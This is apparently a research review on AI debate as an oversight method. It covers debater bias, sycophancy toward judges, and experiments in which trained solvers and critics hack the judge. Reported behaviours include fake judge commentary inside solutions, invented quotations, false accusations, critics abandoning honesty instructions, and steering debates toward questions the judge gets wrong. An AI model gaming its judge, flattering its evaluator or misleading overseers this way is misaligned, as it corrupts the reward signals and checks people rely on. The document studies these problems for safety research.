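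When the spread of agents' views shrinks, they may only be seeking agreement, not moving towards a default view. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents built on a small Llama model reached similar positions in most of 362 discussions, though nobody had asked them to agree. The Republican pairs in the 2024 study suggest that agents aren't only seeking agreement, but Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues didn't measure each model's views without a persona, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

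Models also differ in whether they keep their position when a user argues back. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Most that seemed to have an opinion when asked directly began mirroring the user once the user argued, but Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

Some models never argue the side they are assigned. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had agents with different personas, including an adversary, negotiate a constitution. In two of six model families, the adversary agreed with the others from the start. A debater that did this would lose regardless of which answer was right.

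These results point to a risk for debate but don't measure it. Debate prompts usually tell each side to win and forbid it to concede, whereas the agents in these conversations had no reason to try to win or avoid conceding. Such instructions should reduce open drift, but one side could still get worse arguments.

### A model reading its own copies

*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) used a setup closer to a debate with a judge. A model rated a statement from −10 (disagree) to 10 (agree), read a four-turn debate between two copies of itself, and rated the statement again. Most statements came from the Political Compass questionnaire. Others were about conspiracy theories, and some were nonsense, such as one about whether a red car is faster than a yellow one.

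In a second version of the debate, the copy defending the rater's original opinion was told to argue badly and stammer. If argument quality drove the ratings, they should have shifted more than in the ordinary debate. They did in nine of the 14 combinations of model and language, but shifted less in the other five. Average shifts after ordinary debates ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points, so some models were much easier to sway than others.

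Most models started with progressive views, especially on sexuality, and ordinary debates often reinforced a moderate initial leaning. That would count as amplified bias, but its cause is unclear because the same model serves as both debaters and rater. The favoured side could have had better arguments, or the rater could have already agreed with it.

GPT-4 took more conservative positions on societal questions when debating in Chinese than in English, and Jais, a model built for Arabic, was more conservative in Arabic than in English. A developer who tests for bias only in English could therefore miss a leaning that appears when the model debates in another language.

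### Following the judge instead of the belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated the debaters from the judge and measured the debaters' beliefs beforehand. Their questions have no agreed right answer, and most are moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who is having a hard time. OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 300 questions five times, and the most common answer counted as the model's belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model's answer changed, although a stable answer is only a rough sign of belief.

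Next, the models read a description of a judge designed to conflict with their belief, then chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge read that the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often before a consultancy, in which they faced no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate.

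Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy. The models may also have just been following their prompt, which told them that their goal was to convince the judge and win. Either way, it is a problem when debaters choose their own answers, because if both expect the judge to favour a particular falsehood, both may choose it and neither would argue for the truth.

The experiment doesn't show whether adapting to the judge helps a debater win, because the vindictive judge existed only in the debaters' instructions. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was told to be objective.

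### Does believing a side help a debater win it?

In the simultaneous debates, every pair of models argued every question both ways, and the judge read each debate in both orders. That made 24 verdicts per question. Carro and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a debater rated *D* points above its opponent has an expected win rate of

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

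For example, o3 was rated 98 points above Claude Sonnet 4 overall, which implies that it would win 64% of their debates, and it won 61%. The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its own belief and debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models rated higher when they defended their beliefs.

The researchers take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that one side of a question was easier to defend or that the judge already preferred it. On average, the judge picked the same side in 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on each question, no matter who argued it, while coin tosses would give about 58%. Differences in skill can't explain this consistency, since every model argued each side equally often. The researchers themselves suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial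 role.

The debaters may well have shared those preferences. When a dilemma pitted obeying the law against keeping a promise, for example, the models consistently put the law first. If debaters and judge agree about most dilemmas, the debaters' preferred side will win more often even if they argue both sides equally well. Using judges with assigned beliefs, as in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, could show how much of the advantage depends on the judge.

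The quality ratings strengthen this doubt. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that a single model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also judged them slightly more aggressive, picking them as the less attacking argument in 46% of pairs.

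The models apparently argued better against their beliefs but still lost more often. The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI. Or a debater on the less popular side may give more detail because it has more objections to answer. GPT-5-chat's ratings may also be biased, for example toward detail. But if they are roughly right, the side the models believed won more often because of the position itself, not because the models argued for it better.

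### The advantage of going second

Carro and colleagues reported that the second debater had an advantage in their sequential debates. In five of the six model pairings, the second debater won far more than half of the 290 debates. The exception was o3 against Gemini.

Having the last word may well explain this, but the method of assigning sides could produce the same result. The opening debater chose a side after reading about the judge, and the other debater took the opposite side. Then the models swapped speaking order, and the new opener chose. Suppose both models choose revenge because the judge sounds vindictive. Model X opens for revenge and Model Y replies against it, then they swap. Each model has opened once and argued both sides, but the second speaker has argued against revenge both times.

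Openers often argued against their own belief to suit the imaginary judge, so the second speaker would often have been left with the side that the models, and perhaps the real judge, believed. The effect of speaking last therefore can't be separated from the effect of arguing the more popular side. Assigning sides at random, regardless of who opens, would separate them.

The models' overall ranking was almost the same in simultaneous and sequential debates, with o3 first and Claude second in both. However, GPT-4o did better in simultaneous debates and Gemini in sequential ones.

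### Unequal persuasion and unequal knowledge

An experiment with people found a similar imbalance. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model was assigned one position, the other, or neither. People moved towards whichever position it defended, but they moved further when it said feminism had not gone far enough. They also moved in that direction when the model had no assigned position, which suggests this was its default view.

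Flattery doesn't seem to explain the difference, because GPT-4o accommodated nearly everyone, and this was unrelated to how much their opinions changed. But GPT-4o was told to maintain its assigned position only if it was tenable, so it could have conceded more on one side than the other. The participants may also have been more open to one of the positions. The experiment had no opponent, so it resembles consultancy more than debate.

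Measuring how such an imbalance affects accuracy requires questions with right answers. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) tested models on contested questions about cause and effect in economics. Proprietary models were right 72.5% of the time when the correct answer favoured government intervention and 64.1% of the time when it favoured markets. For open models the gap was 14.2 points.

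A debater defending a correct pro-market answer might therefore have less relevant knowledge than one defending a correct pro-intervention answer. This is a prediction, because the study tested answers rather than speeches. Researchers could easily check it by having models debate the same questions and comparing how often the correct answer wins when it is pro-market with how often it wins when it is pro-intervention.

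### Training data or preference training?

A model could favor one side of a debate because the text it first learned to predict contains better arguments for that side. The bias could also come from preference training, the later stage that rewards highly rated answers, if raters disliked answers that defended the other side.

The most direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training. Both versions would write speeches for both sides, and the same judges would rate them. If a gap in quality between the sides appeared only after preference training, that training would be the likely source. Models trained only to predict text follow instructions poorly, so both versions would need some examples of how to debate, balanced between the sides. Developers could also train two copies of one model on opposite preferences, which would show how much preference training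 can change the gap.

None of these studies includes the first test. The fine-tuning by Taubenfeld and colleagues comes closest to the second, and it shows that both kinds of training can create a leaning. Adding preference training had the largest effect and reduced general knowledge only slightly, but that model had already been trained to predict the text of Republican answers, so the two effects aren't fully separate. Creating a new leaning also doesn't show where Mistral's original one came from.

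The other evidence is more indirect. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that Democratic views may be more common in the training data, but they didn't examine the data. The language differences found by Rennard and colleagues are consistent with an effect of the training text, although preference training may also differ between languages. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* argues that mirroring must come from training rather than from the design of language models in general, because two assistants held their positions. Even if that is right, the comparison doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

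A model's default view may partly be an adaptation to the listener rather than a fixed opinion. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models gave more right-leaning answers when told that a conservative Republican was asking, while a left-leaning cue changed little. Models that started further left tended to move further right (a correlation of 0.80). The paper concludes that the models answer by default as if a Democrat were asking. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because a model that starts further left also has more room to move right. But the explanation is consistent with the debaters that switched sides to suit a judge, and it suggests measuring default views with several descriptions of the listener.

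### Giving each model both sides

Researchers usually have each model argue both sides of every question, so that a stronger debater doesn't help one answer more than the other. But the arguments for one answer can still be better than the arguments for the other.

A simple model of a debate shows why. Suppose debater 1 argues for answer A and debater 2 for answer B. Then

log-odds that A wins = *q* + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) + *b*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

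Here *q* is how much the question and the judge favour A, regardless of who argues it, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the debaters' general skill. Each debater's *x* is 1 if the debater believes the answer it is defending and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the advantage of believing it.

If both debaters believe A, the log-odds are *q* + *b* + (*s*₁ − *s*₂). When they swap sides, the log-odds become *q* + *b* − (*s*₁ − *s*₂). The average is *q* + *b*, so the difference in skill cancels out but the advantage of the believed answer remains.

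Swapping sides changes nothing when the debaters are two copies of the same model, because they have the same skill and beliefs. With *q* = 0 and *b* = 0.4, the answer the model believes wins 60% of debates whichever copy defends it. If the model's beliefs are true on 80% of the questions, the right answer wins 56% of debates (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%). That is better than chance, but the right answer wins only 40% of debates on the questions where the model is wrong, which is where supervision matters most.

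Researchers can measure *b* by pairing models with different beliefs. If one debater believes A and the other believes B, both defend their beliefs in one arrangement and both argue against them in the other. The *b* term is zero in both arrangements, and the average is *q*. Comparing these pairs with pairs in which both debaters believe A, on the same questions and with the same judge, isolates the advantage of belief. This comparison would also resolve the doubt about the 2025 ratings if the models disagree on enough questions. The calculation assumes that belief helps every debater equally, which researchers could test with more pairs of models.

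Pairing models that tend toward opposite answers may be a better remedy than having two copies of one model swap sides, since each answer can then be defended by a model that gives it by default. This won't help with errors that all the available models share. Another option is to train a separate advocate for each side, much as Taubenfeld and colleagues trained a Republican model. That could supply arguments the existing models leave out, but the advocates would need to be checked for equal skill, because unequal training would bring the imbalance back.

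## Does training models to win debates teach them to exploit the judge?

A small bias in the judge can have a large effect on a model trained on thousands of its verdicts, even if that bias never grows.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

Suppose a judge scores each speech as

score = *q* + *kv*

Here *q* is the quality of the speech, *v* is a trait unrelated to the truth, such as a confident tone, and *k* is the weight the judge gives that trait relative to quality. Across the model's speeches, *q* and *v* are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model writes *N* speeches and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-*N* sampling and often use it as a simple substitute for training.

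The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + *k*²). The winning score is therefore *m*√(1 + *k*²) on average, where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Each point of score corresponds on average to 1/(1 + *k*²) points of quality and *k*/(1 + *k*²) points of the trait. Multiplying these gives

average quality of the chosen speech = *m*/√(1 + *k*²)

average trait in the chosen speech = *km*/√(1 + *k*²)

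For 16 speeches, *m* is about 1.77. If *k* is 0.5, choosing the best of 16 raises quality by 1.58 standard deviations and the trait by 0.79. With an unbiased judge, quality would rise by 1.77 and the trait would not change. The bias reduces the improvement in quality by only about a tenth, so someone who measured only quality would see a large improvement and could easily miss the change in style.

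Quality can fall in real training, although it never falls in this model, however many speeches the judge compares. A model in training eventually solves all the problems it can, and after that the differences in score come mostly from the trait. Some tricks also replace good reasoning, as when a model declares a problem flawed instead of solving it.

### When both sides use the same trick

In a debate, the judge compares two speeches, so the verdict depends on the margin

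(*q*₁ − *q*₂) + *k*(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

If both debaters are copies of one model, they learn the trait equally and the second term averages zero. One speech may still show more of the trait than the other and win because of it, but neither answer benefits systematically. Training still changes the speeches, though, and a person who later asks the model a question will get the more confident tone with no opponent to offset it.

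A trait's effect doesn't cancel out if only one role can use the trait. Suppose a critic reads a solution and then attacks it, and sweeping accusations impress the judge, but the solution's author has no equivalent tactic. If training raises the critic's use of such accusations by 0.79 standard deviations, with *k* still at 0.5, the critic's average margin rises by about 0.4 points whether or not the solution is right. If the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the critic would win about 60% of the time.

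Two debaters writing under the same rules can both write more, but when a critic reviews a finished solution, only the critic can add text, including pages of objections.

### Early results from reading comprehension

The first evidence that better debating favors the truth came from selecting arguments rather than training models. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive one without seeing the story under discussion. In their tournament, the more persuasive a debater was overall, the more it gained from being assigned the right answer. Debates between two copies of a more persuasive debater also produced more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

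The pattern held for judges whose preferences hadn't guided the selection. But the choice of language model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else, and a better model may find better quotations. The correlation is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of training one model to win.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters themselves. A small Llama 3 model argued both sides of questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side by the end of the debate. In a tournament between versions of the model, the win rate rose from 31% at the start of this training to 67% at the end. When two copies debated each other, the judge's accuracy rose by four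 percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

Training nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted from the story. The consultants learned to repeat themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the models. The debaters' win rates under this judge and the one used in training had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

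Arnesen and colleagues argue that a tactic that works equally well for true and false answers shouldn't make a judge more accurate. The four-point gain therefore suggests that the debaters learned something useful. They may also have learned tricks that the gain doesn't reveal, because the researchers measured accuracy in debates between two copies of one model, where shared tricks cancel out. A model that learned both to quote more and to bluster more could have produced the same gain. The agreement between judges doesn't rule this out, since both were OpenAI models and may be swayed by the same kinds of bluster.

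The opponents also did little to expose each other's errors. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it instead read speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. It was as accurate in one-round debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-round debates. Debate's main defence against judge hacking is supposed to be an opponent who points out the trick, but that defence seems to have had little effect in this experiment.

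Before training the debaters, the researchers retrained the judge on human verdicts to reduce one of its biases. The original judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Debaters trained against that judge might have learned to exploit it more.

### Training a solver and its critic

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues tests judge hacking more directly because it uses stronger models and much heavier training. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both solver and critic. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not updated during training. It can solve about two-thirds of the problems, which resemble those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The trained model starts slightly below that rate and soon surpasses the judge.

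The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of the training, so they could see when the judge's rewards didn't match them. For comparison, they trained the solver without a critic, and the same judge read only the solutions. They also trained one model on the correct answers to get a rough upper limit on performance.

They measured hacking by how well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

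MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*)/√((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it does not reward a judge for accepting everything. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in MCC as judge hacking, whether it happens because the solver gets wrong answers accepted or because the critic gets right answers rejected.

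| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic, but held up for much longer with one. This matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because developers would use a model as judge mainly on tasks where they have no correct answers to check against. They couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would need a method that tolerates training past that point.

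Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the two other methods, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. That percentage is uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single run, and moving it one point up or down would change the result to about 37% or 57%. Each peak is also the highest stretch of a noisy curve, and a curve that stays high for longer has more chances of a lucky peak. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher but acknowledges that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

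The judge's steadier performance may have another cause. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. The solver therefore learned more slowly, and may have learned to exploit the judge more slowly too. Slower learning alone wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak or a long plateau. Training the solver without a critic at the same reduced rate would show how much of the delay comes from the critic.

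### What the solver learned without an opponent

The changes in the solutions suggest that the critic did more than slow things down. Without a critic, the solver learned to add commentary written as if it came from the judge or an opponent. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and skipped steps. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed.

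That last change relates to Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps only when the judge checks the claims it reads. How much the judge checks seems to depend partly on the text it is given, so a solver can learn to write text that makes the judge check less.

With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other behaviors. The judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

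When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, hacking progressed faster. The smaller set most affected training on correct answers, where models did much better on practised problems than on new ones. The gap in reward from the judge widened only a little. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that exploits those errors would earn rewards on every problem, which could explain why models find tricks so readily.

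Comparing two solutions did not prevent hacking. In a preliminary test, the judge saw two solutions from the same model and rewarded the better one. The solver hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that read one solution at a time. Since a second solution alone didn't help, the difference in the main experiment apparently came from a critic rewarded for finding faults.

### The critic hacks the judge too

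Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting how many words the critic could use. In a post about the experiment, they report that without the limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. They now think debate training probably teaches models to hack the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

This result deserves as much weight as the favourable one. The experiment shows that debate can protect a judge from a solver, but also that it adds a second player, the critic, with an incentive to mislead the judge. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

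In the successful runs, the critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. Its private reasoning had no length limit. The three word limits gave similar training curves and peak accuracy, so the exact number doesn't seem to matter much in this range.

The selection model suggests why a limit helps. Suppose the judge likes two irrelevant traits, length and forceful language, each with a weight of 0.5. Choosing the best of 16 speeches then raises each trait by 0.72 standard deviations and quality by 1.44. If a rule fixes the length, the gain in quality rises to 1.58 and the gain in forceful language to 0.79. Restricting one irrelevant trait therefore strengthens selection for both quality and the remaining irrelevant trait.

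The critics behaved roughly as this predicts. At 150 words they became more aggressive, used more bold type and could occasionally dominate the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. Banning bold type and capitals would be easy, but it would not remove the emphatic wording.

Word limits also prevent critics from fully explaining some real errors, because some errors in a proof take more than 150 words to explain. A critic in that position may do better with a simple accusation. The problem could be worse outside competition mathematics, for instance when a critic has to show that a long piece of research rests on a subtle mistake. Critics might remain more useful if the judge could lift the limit on request, or if it applied only to general comments and not to worked calculations. Those rules would need testing, because a critic could learn to disguise padding as calculation.

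In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting the solution or attacking it. The critic learned this slowly, even though the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it only had to classify them. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. The difficulty of honest persuasion leaves room for tricks that convince the judge more easily.

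### Instructions don't survive the reward

The default instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that matter. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told from the start to attack. Its reward was one minus the solver's, so every honest concession lowered its own reward.

The same pressure also led the solver to stop following bad instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong final answers, it complied at first, but by the end of training it was solving the problems correctly. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a solver with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that giving the right answer was the easier way to win.

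Training on verdicts therefore rewards honesty only when honesty wins the debate, as it usually did for the solver. A critic facing a correct solution loses by reporting honestly. The result is encouraging for models that merely have bad instructions, but it is little evidence about a model that learned to mislead in earlier training, which might be much harder to change.

### A weaker judge and an extra speech

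To test a judge that depends more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. Solvers trained with the reply came close to the accuracy of those trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

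This supports the idea that a longer debate can compensate for a weaker judge. But the speeches got worse. When the debate ended with the critique, the critic relied on bluffs, including invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it wrote in capital letters and made accusations of its own, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics.

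The reply may have helped by partly offsetting the critic's advantage, since the solver could now also use emphatic language after seeing the other side's case. Testing replies without emphatic language would show whether the benefit comes from their content or from matching the critic's tone.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on the open model Qwen3-30B, which also played solver and critic on competition mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose during training, and when the judge was weak, it rose more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, general terms. In the version with two critic turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution before attacking it in the last speech. The judge, a small Llama model, rejected a growing number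 of correct solutions.

A solver can improve even when the judge keeps rejecting its correct work, because it learns from differences in reward. In the Qwen experiment, training compared each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same problem. If the critic's trick lowers the reward for every attempt equally, the comparison doesn't change. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, argues more generally that a solver can become more accurate even if the judge does not, as long as the judge's verdicts remain informative on average.

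A hypothetical example shows how far the two can separate. Suppose 90 of every 100 solutions are right.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns the trick | 90% | 30% | 88% | 0.49 |
| After | 40% | 5% | 45.5% | 0.22 |

The judge is now wrong more often than right, but a right solution is still eight times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The solver can still learn, but more slowly, because the difference between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 35. If the critic improves until it wins almost everything, the difference disappears and the solver is no longer rewarded more for being right than for being wrong. This may have happened in the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, where accuracy collapsed once the critic dominated.

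Kenton and colleagues say a key difference is that the Qwen experiment used easier problems than theirs. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and the judge could already assess most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the Qwen researchers shortened the model's reasoning. In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's weights.

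Easy problems could well encourage hacking. If nearly every solution is right, the critic rarely has a real error to report and can win only by misleading the judge. In the Google DeepMind experiment, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so looking for errors was rewarded more often.

But easy problems can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw the critic take over on hard problems too before they limited its words. The word limit is a more likely cause of the difference. The judge's strength also matters. Even short critiques easily swayed Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, and hacking in the Qwen experiment developed more slowly with a stronger judge. Each version of the Qwen experiment was run only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

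The Qwen experiment and the main version of the Google DeepMind experiment shared two other rules that may well encourage hacking. The critic was rewarded for getting the solution rejected, whether or not the solution was right, and it had the last word. Because the experiments shared these rules, the rules can't explain why hacking got out of control with only one of the critics. Running the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit, and again with harder problems, would separate the two main explanations.

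### Does the critic need training at all?

If training turns the critic into a threat, one alternative is to train only the solver. Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting speeches from a large pool instead of training a model. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. In a longer version, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. This took more than 50,000 speeches per question and cost about $500. A weaker model then scored each exchange.

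The pool allowed the researchers to vary how hard each side was trying to win. If a speech ranks *r*th from the bottom among *N* speeches, the probability that it is the best of *n* random picks is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

Raising *n* shifts the choice towards the speeches the judge likes most. The researchers could raise *n* for the solver, the critic or both, and then check how often the chosen solution was right.

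On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval made them win more often but also made them less accurate. Adding a critique reversed the drop in accuracy. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving it more time to think was more useful than debate.

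On average, however, critiques selected to win were about as useful as ordinary ones. In a follow-up analysis on the same page, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on the programming questions when the solver could reply. Much of the benefit of having many critiques may therefore come from reducing random error in the score. Averaging wouldn't remove a preference that the judge shows every time.

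One of the published examples also shows that a winning critique can be wrong in its details. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching network. An ineffective critique left the judge 59% confident in the program, while a selected one reduced that to zero by working out a small case, a walk that starts from the middle of three points in a row. The program's answer of six is wrong for this case, but so is the critique's answer of four. The correct answer is five, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more on average. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a false calculation, and selection for winning rewarded the critique that contained it.

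Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In their preliminary runs, using a fixed critic was no better than using none, and sometimes worse.

The two results may both be right. Best-of-*N* selection works on one question at a time and can only choose among outputs the model already produces. Training can spread a trick from one question to all the others and develop behaviour that the original model would almost never show. A fixed critic may therefore withstand best-of-*N* selection but fail against training, because the solver eventually finds something the critic doesn't notice. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and also couldn't rule out small benefits from a stronger critic.

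If that explanation is correct, developers can't avoid the problem by freezing the critic. They could try updating it only occasionally, or training it on questions with known answers and then using it on questions without them. The second option would reward the critic for being right instead of for winning, but progress was slow in the test with correct verdicts, which suggests that this option would also need a judge who is easier to convince of the truth.

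### One model in both roles

After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. In their post, they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the client's guilt, and they accept that the critic may lie. On this view, a dishonest critic is harmless as long as it makes the solver more accurate.

The solver and the critic share the same weights, so discarding the critic's speeches doesn't discard what the model learned while writing them. If training rewards invented quotations in one role, the model may become more willing to invent them elsewhere, including in answers that no opponent checks. Kenton and colleagues similarly fear that ordinary reward hacking could generalise into a broader tendency to misbehave, and preventing that is their main reason for using debate.

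Accuracy on mathematics problems can't show whether the critic's habits spread. Researchers could test this by giving the model ordinary tasks, such as summarising a document accurately, before and after debate training and counting how often it makes things up. Training the critic as a separate model would avoid sharing weights but would take twice the memory.

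## What do the theoretical arguments for debate assume about the judge?

The mathematical arguments for debate mostly leave out the weaknesses in judges that trained models learn to exploit. These arguments come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem takes to solve. Most of them treat the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. A debate protocol is meant to settle a long question while consulting the oracle only a few times. Whether the debate reaches a true conclusion depends on what kind of mistakes the oracle makes and who chooses the questions it answers.

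### Two per cent of the questions

Suppose a judge is wrong on 2% of the small questions that a debate can end on. If the errors are random, every question has a 2% chance of being judged wrongly, and asking the judge three times and taking the majority answer reduces that to about 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones.

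Suppose the judge always gets the same 2% of questions wrong. Repeating a question doesn't help, because the judge gives the same wrong answer. A random question would still cause an error only 2% of the time, but debaters can steer the argument toward questions the judge gets wrong. A debater that can take the argument in five directions at each of three turns can reach 5³ = 125 final questions. If the bad questions are evenly scattered, the chance that at least one is within reach is 1 − 0.98¹²⁵, or about 92%. With a fourth turn, it is practically certain.

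| Who chooses the final question | Wrong verdicts, random errors | Wrong verdicts, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random draw) | 2% | 2% |
| Random draw, majority of three verdicts | 0.1% | 2% |
| A debater who can reach 125 questions | 2% | up to 92% |
| The same debater, majority of three verdicts | 0.1% | up to 92% |

The 92% is an upper bound, because a debater can exploit an error only if it knows where the judge goes wrong and the error favours its side, and the opponent may steer the argument elsewhere. But training on verdicts rewards a debater for learning where the judge goes wrong, and a debater that writes the sub-questions may have far more than five directions to choose from.

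### The judge's answer as the truth

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, studied debaters with realistic limits on computing power. In their example, one debater reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The other checks each step and can stop the review at one it thinks is wrong, and human raters judge only that step. When the first debater excludes a study as clearly flawed, it must also estimate how likely a person is to call the study flawed, say 75%. If the second debater disputes that step, raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if about 75% of them call it flawed.

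They prove that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the review. The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human answers, that people could in principle check the whole review, and that small changes in the human answers would barely affect the result. It also takes the raters' answers as the standard of truth. If three in four raters would call a sound study flawed because they share a misconception about study design, a debater who says 75% beats one who gives a low figure because the study is sound.

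The theorem therefore guarantees the conclusion people would reach by checking every step, so at best the outcome inherits any bias in their judgments. The outcome can be worse when the debater also chooses the plan and the argument for it, which the paper allows. The debater then needs only one argument whose false step is among the 2% that people get wrong, and that argument would pass even a complete check.

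The condition on small changes offers little protection against systematic errors. It requires that if no human answer changes in probability by more than *δ*, the result changes by at most *Kδ*. With *K* = 5, moving every answer by one percentage point moves the result by at most five. But a systematic error can move a single answer from 5% to 95%. The limit is then 450 points, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some subset of questions. They also checked a version of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, but that doesn't establish whether people resemble the oracle.

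Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little a judge needs to read. One debater writes out a computation as a network of simple logical operations, called gates, and the other points to a gate it claims is wrong. The judge reads the gate's location and compares its output with its two inputs. For a network of *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. The paper gives a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input, but that is closer to a minimum, since a network of a trillion gates would require up to 43.

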